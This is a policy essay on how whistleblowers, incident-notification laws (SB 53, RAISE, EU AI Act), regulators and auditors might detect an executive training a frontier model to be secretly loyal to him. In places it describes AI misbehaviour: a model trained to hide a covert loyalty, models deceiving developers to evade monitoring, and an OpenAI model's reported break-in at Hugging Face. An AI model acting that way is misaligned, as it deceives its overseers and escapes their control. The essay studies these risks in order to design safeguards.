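Employees usually raise concerns inside the company first, and SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to do so. Every month, the company must update the employee who made the report on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. The board could then learn things that management would rather keep from it.

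SB 53's exception for reports that accuse an officer or director offers limited protection. The company does not have to share such a report with the accused person, but it still may. It must still share the report with the other officers, even if they are the accused person's friends. And a witness who knows that someone is tampering with the training data, but not who ordered it, cannot accuse anyone by name, so the report could go to the executive responsible.

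Anonymity also depends on how many people knew the reported facts. The Institute for Law & AI points out that developers can probably work out who made a report, and that SB 53 does not explicitly bar them from trying. OpenAI promises that it cannot see data identifying people who use its anonymous Integrity Line, but that would not help much if only five people knew the facts in the report.

### What the companies promise

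OpenAI has the most detailed whistleblowing policy published by any leading developer. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a group that supports insiders at AI companies, called it the most comprehensive of its kind. Under the policy, employees may go to outside authorities without telling the company first, and OpenAI forbids retaliation against anyone who reports in good faith. The company aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and give an update within 30 days.

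Reports of misconduct at OpenAI can lead to a formal investigation, but OpenAI states that its process for AI safety concerns is not one. For a safety concern, the compliance team consults experts and considers whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may then close the matter as a business decision or pass it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. Treating safety concerns differently makes sense for honest disagreements about whether a model is ready to release, because an investigator could not settle them.

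In the test case, though, the outcome could depend on how the compliance team classifies the report. If the team treats a secret loyalty as self-dealing, which OpenAI lists as misconduct, it could interview people and gather documents. If it treats the report as a concern about the model's behaviour, it might ask whether the right decision-makers know, and the executive already does. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before assigning a misconduct case, and it may notify the board's audit committee. But the investigator then reports to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome, and the policy does not specify who that is when the accused is the chief executive.

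Anthropic has published a narrower policy. It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, while unpublished policies deal with other misconduct, according to AIWI. Outside evaluators and research partners also appear able to use it, which is more generous than SB 53. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who shares risk decisions with the chief executive. Since October 2024, Anthropic has promised a way to report that officer's own conduct to the board.

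A secret loyalty might not count as a breach, because Anthropic recommends internal controls that bind the chief executive but does not promise them. An employee would need to find a more specific rule, such as one on logging development work.

Other developers have published less. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey of AI companies, xAI said it had a policy but had not published it, and Anthropic said the same at the time. The Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer. Outsiders cannot judge an unpublished policy, and employees may not know it well either. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their companies' policies. AIWI campaigns for companies to publish these policies, so an independent survey would be better evidence.

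Internal hotlines work reasonably well for ordinary misconduct. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied nearly two million reports from the records of NAVEX, which also runs Anthropic's anonymous channel. Firms whose employees reported more later faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. This may be because the reports helped managers fix problems, or because better-run firms attract more reports. Both explanations assume that managers want to hear about misconduct, unlike the Enron chairman whom Sherron Watkins warned.

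### OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, left in 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. To keep nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned, he had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali and colleagues describe how he refused, expecting to lose the money. Other departing employees received similar terms, and the agreement barred them from revealing that it existed. This hid the practice from the public and from colleagues who might have objected.

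The news site Vox revealed the agreements in May 2024. Altman wrote that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to people's shares and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents from 2023, bearing his signature, that gave OpenAI broad power to take shares back. He was therefore in a position to know about the clauses, though his signature does not prove that he had read them. OpenAI removed the terms, told former employees they could keep their shares and released most of them from their promises.

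In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism and to create an anonymous way to reach directors, regulators and independent experts. They also wanted protection for employees who went public after other channels had failed.

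A month later, whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate OpenAI's agreements. Their lawyers' press release (Luskin, 2024) called the contracts illegal because they blocked reports to federal authorities. The commission's rules forbid companies to use confidentiality agreements in this way. OpenAI denied ever barring such reports and published its whistleblowing policy that October. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* questioned how much of the policy was public relations. The policy has since become more detailed, however, and SB 53 now bans contracts that block protected reports by covered employees.

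Anthropic, like OpenAI, had included non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. It acknowledged this in July 2024 and said that people who had signed them were free to raise safety concerns. In 2025, Meta used such a clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former executive, from promoting a critical memoir. Meta defended this by saying she had signed voluntarily, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025).

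The 2024 dispute is partly encouraging because one employee's refusal and a few news stories changed a powerful company's policy. But the agreements had worked until then. Lawyers had drafted them for ordinary commercial reasons, and they would have served an executive with worse intentions just as well.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Employers have less need for gag clauses if staff expect to be fired for talking to outsiders. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a breach of trust in handling sensitive information. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no details.

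The three researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, though talking to METR was his job. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, 2026) adds the other two researchers' accounts. Wang said she accidentally opened an executive's email and reported it within minutes. Balesni, who was working with other companies on keeping AI reasoning readable, said he was told OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

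Koch and his co-authors help whistleblowers and are openly critical of OpenAI, so they are not neutral. OpenAI may have evidence it cannot publish without revealing more secrets. Outsiders cannot settle the question, which is a problem for any employee deciding whether to speak up.

Even if the researchers are right, whistleblower laws might not protect them. SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to METR. It also doesn't clearly cover reports to the trustees who elect most of Anthropic's directors. An employee who warned a trustee about the chief executive might therefore have weaker protection than one who took the same concern to the chief executive.

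Leaders can also dismiss a whistleblower and give another reason. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. SB 53 makes such cases easier for covered employees to win. Once an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The state can fine a developer at most $10,000 for retaliation. A lawsuit is a bigger threat, because a judge can order temporary relief and award damages.

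### What happens to people who speak

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 17% of the frauds that the company itself did not reveal, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%), whose jobs included looking for fraud. Journalists and industry-specific regulators exposed 13% each.

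In 82% of the cases where an employee whistleblower's name was public, the employee reported being fired, leaving under pressure or having their duties significantly changed. Those who stayed anonymous may have done better, and some of the named employees might have lost their jobs anyway. Still, colleagues who see these outcomes have good reason to keep quiet.

Tips are more common in cases that are less relevant here. In the 1,921 frauds covered by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 global report, 43% came to light through a tip, and over half of those tips came from employees. Most of these frauds were crimes against the employer, such as an accountant stealing money, and the employer welcomed the reports. The 216 frauds are more relevant because the company's leaders were often responsible. Both studies leave out the many frauds that nobody detects.

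### False reports

Some accusations will be wrong, because an engineer may misunderstand a legitimate security test or a rival may invent a plot. Investigators cannot seize a company's computers every time someone suspects the chief executive, so they have to consider how often such reports are true.

Suppose a plot is under way at ten of 1,000 companies. If 100 people know about each plot, someone reports about nine of the ten. Suppose also that 5% of the other 990 companies produce a false report, which adds about 50. About 15% of accusations are then true. If only five people know about each plot, someone reports just one of the ten, but there are still about 50 false reports, because those come from people who were never in on a plot. Only about 2% of accusations are then true.

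A plotter who involves fewer people therefore faces fewer witnesses who speak, and investigators have less reason to believe those who do. The invented numbers exaggerate the loss of credibility, since a real report from inside the team might contain details that a false one could not. Investigators could check those details against logs held outside leadership's control, if any exist. The law also need not protect liars. SB 53 requires whistleblowers to have reasonable cause to believe what they report, and the EU directive requires member states to penalise people who knowingly report false information.

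### Paying witnesses

Money could compensate whistleblowers for a lost career. Under a 2010 law, the Securities and Exchange Commission pays them between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects when these exceed $1 million. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, where they could often claim a share of what the government recovered, compared with 14% in other industries. This suggests that rewards matter, but they may not explain the whole gap because the industries also differ in other ways.

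British financial regulators rejected rewards for whistleblowers in 2014 because they saw no evidence that rewards produced more or better reports. They also worried that people might entrap colleagues or wait for a fraud to grow. But when Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) compared American courts that interpreted the reward laws more or less generously, they found that greater generosity led to more lawsuits and to a larger share ending in settlements. This suggests that rewards did not mainly attract worthless claims.

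A share of the penalty would be a poor reward for exposing a power grab. Suppose an engineer thinks there is an 80% chance of losing $3 million in future pay and shares by speaking up, and a 30% chance that investigators confirm the report. The expected loss is $2.4 million, so a reward paid only on confirmation has to be at least $8 million to cover it. SB 53's largest fine is $1 million per violation, so even a 30% share would bring only $300,000. If the secret loyalty broke no law, there would be no fine to share. A fixed payment from a public fund would work better, perhaps with an independent panel deciding whether the danger was real.

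The US Whistleblower Protection Act for AI would compensate whistleblowers rather than reward them. Employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and twice their lost pay. This might be enough for someone who expected to win in court, but it would not tempt a well-paid member of the executive's inner circle.

### Classified projects

Secrecy laws can close off most whistleblowing channels. If a developer works on classified government systems, employees with security clearances may commit a crime by describing that work to a journalist, an outside evaluator or a director without clearance. They can lawfully report to certain congressional committees or to an agency's inspector general, though Trump's dismissals of inspectors general in 2025 showed how little protection they have themselves.

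Losing a security clearance can also end an employee's career, and courts rarely reconsider a decision to revoke one. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that an administrative appeals board could not review the merits of a clearance denial. Congress has since given intelligence employees and contractors some protection against losing a clearance in retaliation, but those cases are handled mostly by government offices rather than ordinary courts.

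SB 53 also leaves room for secrecy. It does not count risks from the federal government's lawful activity as catastrophic, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The EU directive leaves member states' rules on classified information in place. An executive could therefore lawfully narrow the group of people whom staff may tell by moving a project into a classified programme. But the move would also bring in government officials, who might object to a loyalty to someone other than the government.

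### Who acts on the report

Even a credible report from a protected whistleblower has to reach someone with the power to stop the project. In California, a covered employee would most likely go to the attorney general. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in when nobody has broken the law. The state's emergency office, which receives the developers' own incident reports, has no clear power to make them change anything. No federal agency has established authority over these risks.

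A report that OpenAI's chief executive was using a model for himself could concern the charity's mission and the company's agreement with the state, which the attorney general can enforce in court. If there was evidence of a plot against the government, the FBI could investigate a conspiracy without waiting for harm. But at an earlier stage, when an engineer has seen only some strange training data, both offices might lack the technical staff to understand the report.

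A director might act faster. The board can dismiss the chief executive, and under SB 53 anonymous reports should reach it within three months. That is far too slow for the test case, because the company could finish training the model and begin using it by then. An urgent report would need to reach both an independent director and someone who can freeze the training run and preserve the logs on the same day, while the board investigates the accusation.

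## Duties to notify government, and what happens when government benefits

The law can require a developer to report dangerous events itself, so that officials do not have to wait for an employee to risk their career by reporting them. California and the European Union already have such notification duties, and New York's begin on 1 January 2027. These duties help against a power grab only if the company must report what its leaders are doing and the officials who read the report want to stop those leaders.

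### What the laws require

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, causes actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
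- Outside a test, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act covers almost the same incidents but gives companies less time to report them, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March, also lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write rules. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that only the attorney general can enforce the act and that private citizens cannot sue under it.

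The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, as a death, serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The Act requires reports "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets specific deadlines. Most leading American developers signed the Code's safety chapter in 2025, but Meta refused.

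| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious security breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for most other harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
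| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to act | The emergency office can review reports and pass them on. The attorney general can sue for fines. | The new office can write rules. The attorney general can sue for fines. | The European Commission can demand information, test the model, and order the company to restrict or withdraw it |

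For a company with worldwide turnover of $50 billion, the largest EU fine would be $1.5 billion. That is 500 times the largest New York fine reported in eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. The Commission can also take a model off the European market.

A second duty in SB 53 directly covers unreleased models. Large developers must send the emergency office summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on "another reasonable schedule specified by the large frontier developer". A company could propose a slower schedule, and a company that did few assessments would have little to summarise. The summaries are confidential, and the office must limit access to staff who need to see them.

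### Who decides that something has happened

The company usually decides whether it has anything to report. In California and New York, members of the public can also report incidents, but few of them know what happens inside a developer.

The break-in at Hugging Face by an OpenAI model in July 2026 shows how much these definitions leave to the developer's judgement. Nobody was hurt, so it probably did not meet SB 53's definition of a loss of control. It would have been reportable only if the model had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that showed a higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI would have had to judge this about a model it was not monitoring. The 15 days to report it would have started only when OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, which took about a week.

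Misuse by leaders fits the definitions even less well. An executive who authorises access to an unreleased model's weights can have a secret loyalty to himself trained into the model without any unauthorised access. The clause on deception fits best, since the model hides its loyalty from everyone else at the company. But that clause also requires increased catastrophic risk, which a bloodless coup might not involve.

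EU law could cover some abuses that cause no physical harm, such as using a model to spy on people illegally. But a model built to be loyal to someone has not breached anyone's rights if it has not yet received orders. The Code of Practice also requires companies to look for risks beyond the four it names, which are mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It lists concentration of power as an example of a risk they might consider, but each company decides whether that risk applies to its own model.

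SB 53's deadlines also pose a problem because they begin when the developer discovers an incident. American courts normally treat what a chief executive knows as known to the company, but they make an exception when the executive was acting against the company's interests. A plotter's lawyers could therefore argue that the company had discovered nothing. Prosecutors might win that argument, but they would first have to find out about the plot some other way.

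Leaders would find it harder to avoid a duty that depended on events anyone could count. The EU already has one. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has used, or will use, more than 10^25 operations in training. The company can argue that the model is not dangerous, but it must report the model first. American banks must similarly report every cash transaction above $10,000, whether or not they suspect a crime.

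The government could likewise require developers to report whenever they give someone unlogged access to a frontier model, remove a model's safety training, or cut the number of people who can use their best model below 20. Each of these can have an innocent explanation, so most reports would uncover no wrongdoing. American banks file around 20 million cash reports a year, far too many to read closely, but a handful of AI developers would file few enough for a small office to follow up on them.

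### The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts

Members of Congress want to move some of these decisions to the federal government. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three bills as they stood on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside companies. Congress has not passed any of the three.

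The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

The July text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defined an incident better than SB 53. Theft of model weights or loss of control counted even if nobody was hurt, so the Hugging Face break-in would have been much harder to leave out. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports. But the bill still referred to "unauthorized" access, and a chief executive can authorise access. It also copied SB 53's exception for the federal government's lawful activity. Developers would have reported incidents through a confidential channel, and the public could not have used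 freedom-of-information law to obtain the regulator's assessment reports, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. He adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and describes the arrangement as "like a secret regulatory regime".

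A licensing law would be better than a secret practice, because it could state the grounds for refusing a model and let a court review the decision. But under such a law, a commerce secretary who answers to the president could approve a model sooner if its developer offered the government special access. Requiring approval for releases also does little about a model that the developer's leadership never intends to release.

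### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Officials who receive a report may want the capability it describes. The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, shows what a government may do to get an AI model on its own terms.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The two then failed to agree on how the Pentagon could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

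In February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. The government designated the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might let someone sabotage or spy on government systems. The Defense Department relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts, and the courts disagreed.

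In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation illegal, calling it "unlawful retaliation" and seeing no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design to prevent it from performing national-security functions" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

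On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling, according to Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding* (2026). Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. It also argues that the secretary skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The full court had not decided by 20 November. Morse expects it to rehear the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it on defence work.

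The department has a serious argument. Voters elect a government to decide how the army operates, so a supplier that can veto lawful operations has political power that nobody gave it. Concern about secret loyalties also comes from the fear that a developer might secretly change a model's behaviour. If someone told the Pentagon that a chief executive had made a military model loyal to himself, the Pentagon would have good reason to act.

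But Katsas's description would also fit a model whose developer had trained it to refuse to help a president seize power. Officials who wanted that help could call the refusal a defect and the developer a security risk. So the government is likely to respond well to a report that a company is plotting against it, and badly to one suggesting that its own use of a model needs limits.

### The request to pause cryptography research

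During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei reports that they told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests AI models. The companies had not broken the encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all of them paused it.

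The discussions had been going on since the summer, but the public heard nothing until 2 December, when three federal bodies, including the NSA, announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. A separate NSA notice that day called the discoveries "a significant threat", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

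The next day, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team working closely with the agency. The NSA made the request weeks before the public learned of it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The NSA has since disputed the reports and says it is not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

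The companies published a joint statement on 5 December. Anthropic (2026) explained that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, had reported them promptly, and had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". The companies said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or say exactly when they found the weaknesses.

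There is a good case for this secrecy. Publishing a way to break encryption before banks and hospitals have replaced it helps thieves. Security researchers routinely give a software company time to fix a flaw before they describe it in public. Both developers plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, and other organisations need time too. VandeHei describes the NSA's role as secret regulation but still considers the government's handling of the discoveries smart and proactive.

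But the NSA has its own use for software flaws. Former officials told The Washington Post in 2017 that the agency had used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years, and that it warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen its hacking tool. Hackers linked to North Korea then used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which hit more than 200,000 computers and disrupted British hospitals. In January 2020, the agency did report another serious Windows flaw to Microsoft, but outsiders could not see at the time how it made either decision.

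No evidence suggests that anyone has misused the 2026 discoveries, but the request as reported would have left a few people at two companies and an intelligence agency with knowledge that nobody else had and good reasons to keep it secret. An executive planning a power grab would want the same secrecy. The public could trust this arrangement more if the secrecy had an end date and if someone who would not gain from reading other people's messages could check how the findings were used. The Commerce Department office may be better suited to this than the NSA, though both answer to the president.

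Existing notification duties would probably not have revealed the discoveries. Nobody had died, no model had escaped, and finding a weakness in mathematics during a test is not an incident under SB 53, though the finding might have appeared in a confidential summary of internal-use risk. The companies' decision to tell the government promptly therefore counts in their favour, but a leader with worse intentions could have stayed silent without obviously breaking that law.

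### The regulator that pursued Wirecard's critics

Officials who have no use for a developer's capabilities may still want the company to succeed because it runs their computer systems, employs many voters or makes their country look like a leader in technology.

In September 2018, the payments company Wirecard joined the DAX, the index of Germany's 30 largest listed companies. On 30 January 2019, the Financial Times began publishing evidence from an insider that staff in Singapore had falsified accounts. Singapore police searched Wirecard's offices there on 8 February. Ten days later, the German regulator BaFin banned new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months, the first time it had imposed such a ban for a single company. In April, it filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists and several investors, whom it suspected of manipulating the market.

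Wirecard collapsed in June 2020, 16 months after BaFin's ban, having admitted that €1.9 billion probably did not exist. Investors who had taken the ban as a sign that the company was sound lost nearly everything. Prosecutors dropped their investigation of the journalists that September, and BaFin's president lost his job the following January.

Nobody has shown that BaFin knew of the fraud. Prosecutors in Munich had passed on a warning from Wirecard that speculators were planning an attack on its shares. Short sellers do sometimes spread false rumours, so BaFin's suspicion was not absurd. But BaFin also had incentives to believe the company. Some BaFin employees were trading Wirecard shares, and German politicians were proud of a successful technology firm. Chancellor Angela Merkel raised Wirecard's plans on a visit to China in September 2019, months after the allegations appeared. The European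 Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) later criticised BaFin for reporting to the finance ministry so often and in such detail that its independence was at risk.

ESMA itself had approved the ban in 2019, largely on the basis of BaFin's account. A second authority therefore adds little if it relies on the first for information. Singapore's police did better because they looked at the documents themselves, and the company mattered much less to Singapore than to Germany.

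An AI developer could defend itself as Wirecard did, by discrediting its critics. If an engineer told officials that the chief executive was misusing a model, the company could reply that the engineer was leaking secrets that China wanted. Officials would find this easier to believe if their ministry relied on the model. The Pentagon was able to drop Anthropic because OpenAI and xAI had accepted its terms. A government with only one capable supplier would have to choose between investigating that company and keeping the government's own systems running.

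### Officials who take part

The worst recipient of a warning is an official who is involved in the plot. President Yoon's defence minister helped prepare martial law in South Korea, so a warning sent to the defence ministry would have alerted the plotters to a leak.

Companies and intelligence agencies have broken the law together before. From 1945 to 1975, three American telegraph companies secretly gave the NSA and its predecessors copies of international telegrams under a programme called SHAMROCK. The companies knew this was probably illegal. Their executives asked for protection, and in 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal assured them that the government would not prosecute them. By the programme's last years, NSA analysts were selecting about 150,000 messages a month to read. The government would have learned little from a duty to notify it, because it was already receiving the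 telegrams.

SHAMROCK ended when a Senate committee began investigating. Nobody was trying to overthrow the government, and the companies seem to have acted mostly out of wartime habit and patriotism. But the programme lasted 30 years, which suggests that a secret shared by a company and an agency can be very stable, because neither can expose the other without exposing itself.

A chief executive and a president could help each other. The president could classify the project, promise not to prosecute, and use SB 53's exception for lawful federal activity. The chief executive could supply a model that does not refuse instructions. Together they would control the evidence and the officials who are supposed to receive it.

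### Secret briefings to congressional leaders

The United States usually handles secrets that are too dangerous to publish by telling a few members of Congress. The law normally requires the president to notify the intelligence committees of both houses about covert operations. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may tell only the "Gang of Eight", which consists of each party's leader in each house and its senior member on each intelligence committee.

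The arrangement has advantages. Half of the eight belong to the party that does not hold the presidency, and the group can keep a secret. Several members knew before the raid that the CIA thought it had found Osama bin Laden, and nobody leaked it.

Notification duties have been much less effective at stopping the activities disclosed. In October 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect some Americans' communications without warrants. The White House briefed a few congressional leaders but did not let them consult staff or colleagues. After a briefing in July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice-President Dick Cheney by hand that he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the activities. He kept a copy of the letter in a safe, and the programme continued.

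Officials inside the executive branch achieved more. In March 2004, Justice Department lawyers concluded that part of the programme was unlawful, and the acting attorney general and the FBI director prepared to resign over it. Bush then changed the programme. The public learned about it from The New York Times in December 2005. In 2008, Congress gave the telephone companies that had cooperated immunity from lawsuits.

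In practice, the president also decides when to brief the eight members of Congress. Trump did not tell them before the January 2020 strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Since 2010, a president who limits a briefing has had to give reasons in writing and reconsider the limit after 180 days, but AI developers can train and use a new model in less time. These rules concern the government's own intelligence work, and it is unclear whether they would cover what a company tells officials about its models.

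Briefed legislators can reveal secrets in Congress without being prosecuted, though they almost never do. In 1971, Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into the record of a subcommittee. The Supreme Court held the next year that the Constitution protected him from prosecution for doing so. A senator who learned of a power grab could announce it in the same way. The Senate could still punish a senator who was wrong, which is one reason to give briefed legislators their own cleared technical staff. Rockefeller, after being briefed on wiretaps, told Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and a briefing on a model's training data would be harder to follow.

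### Telling several bodies at once

No single office is a safe recipient, so a better rule would send the same notice to several bodies with different interests. How their interests differ matters more than how many bodies there are.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the president wants a developer's project to continue, in which case no federal agency will act against it. Otherwise, each notified agency has an independent 60% chance of acting. If only one agency is notified, the chance that it acts is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. With three agencies, the chance that at least one acts is 0.7 × (1 − 0.4^3), or about 66%, and notifying more agencies cannot raise it above 70%.

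If a state attorney general and a foreign institute replaced two of the three agencies, and each had a 60% chance of acting whatever the president wants, the chance that someone acts would stay at 93.6% when the president is not involved. When he is involved, it would rise from zero to 1 − 0.4^2, or 84%. The overall chance would therefore be 0.7 × 0.936 + 0.3 × 0.84, or about 91%. These figures are invented, and they overstate the value of the outsiders, who may act without being able to stop anything.

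Each extra recipient might also leak the notice. If each has a 3% chance of leaking it, a notice sent to five bodies has about a one in seven chance of getting out. If the notice describes a method of breaking encryption, a leak could be worse than the danger the notice was meant to reduce.

The possible recipients have different strengths:

- **Congressional committees** can demand documents and testimony, and they have staff. Their independence depends on elections. The Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and Hashim and colleagues expect many more hearings and subpoenas once they do. A committee led by the president's own party might ask for nothing.
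- **Courts** can order a company or an agency to stop, but they need someone to argue the other side. From 2006, judges on the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court repeatedly approved the NSA's collection of most Americans' telephone records after hearing only from the government. In 2015, after Edward Snowden had leaked the programme and a civil liberties group had sued, an ordinary appeals court held that the law did not allow it.
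- **State attorneys general** mostly win their own elections and owe the president nothing. California's can enforce SB 53 and the state's agreement with OpenAI. But a federal contract can override SB 53, and the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes. A state office would also struggle to judge a technical report without help.
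- **Foreign institutes** can provide that help. The UK's AI Security Institute has already got past one OpenAI model's safeguards, and the European AI Office has legal powers of its own. They cannot search a building in San Francisco, however, and their governments might want the capability too. On cryptography the UK would be a poor choice, since its signals intelligence agency is one of the NSA's closest partners.

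SB 53 already allows California's attorney general and emergency office to share incident reports and whistleblowers' reports with the legislature, the governor or the federal government. But these offices choose whether to share a report and with whom, so it could stay in one office or reach the officials it concerns.

A two-part notice would reduce the risk of leaks. Every recipient would get a short statement of which model was involved, the kind of capability or incident, how many people had access, and which agency had the details. Only that agency would get the technical report, and the developer would file a sealed, dated copy with a court. A state attorney general could then ask what the agency had done without receiving sensitive technical details, such as how to break encryption.

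The seal also needs a time limit. For the cryptography findings, a court could have set a date in mid-2027, when the developers expect to have replaced their own vulnerable systems. The committees and attorneys general would see the full report on that date unless the agency persuaded a judge that the danger remained, with a lawyer arguing the other side. If the short statements showed that only a handful of people could use a model, any recipient could ask for an earlier hearing.

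## Outside auditors and evaluators

A developer writes its own notices to government, so its leaders can leave things out. Outside reviewers who examine the company's models, records or claims could catch some of these omissions. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Most reviews so far have assessed whether AI models are dangerous, and reviewers would need different records to catch an executive who misuses one.

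### What a reviewer would need

Suppose again that an executive and a few engineers are training an unreleased model to be secretly loyal to him. Access records might show that only six people can use the model. Usage logs would show what those six ask it to do, and training records would show what data went into it and who approved that data. A reviewer could also test the model and interview engineers without a manager in the room.

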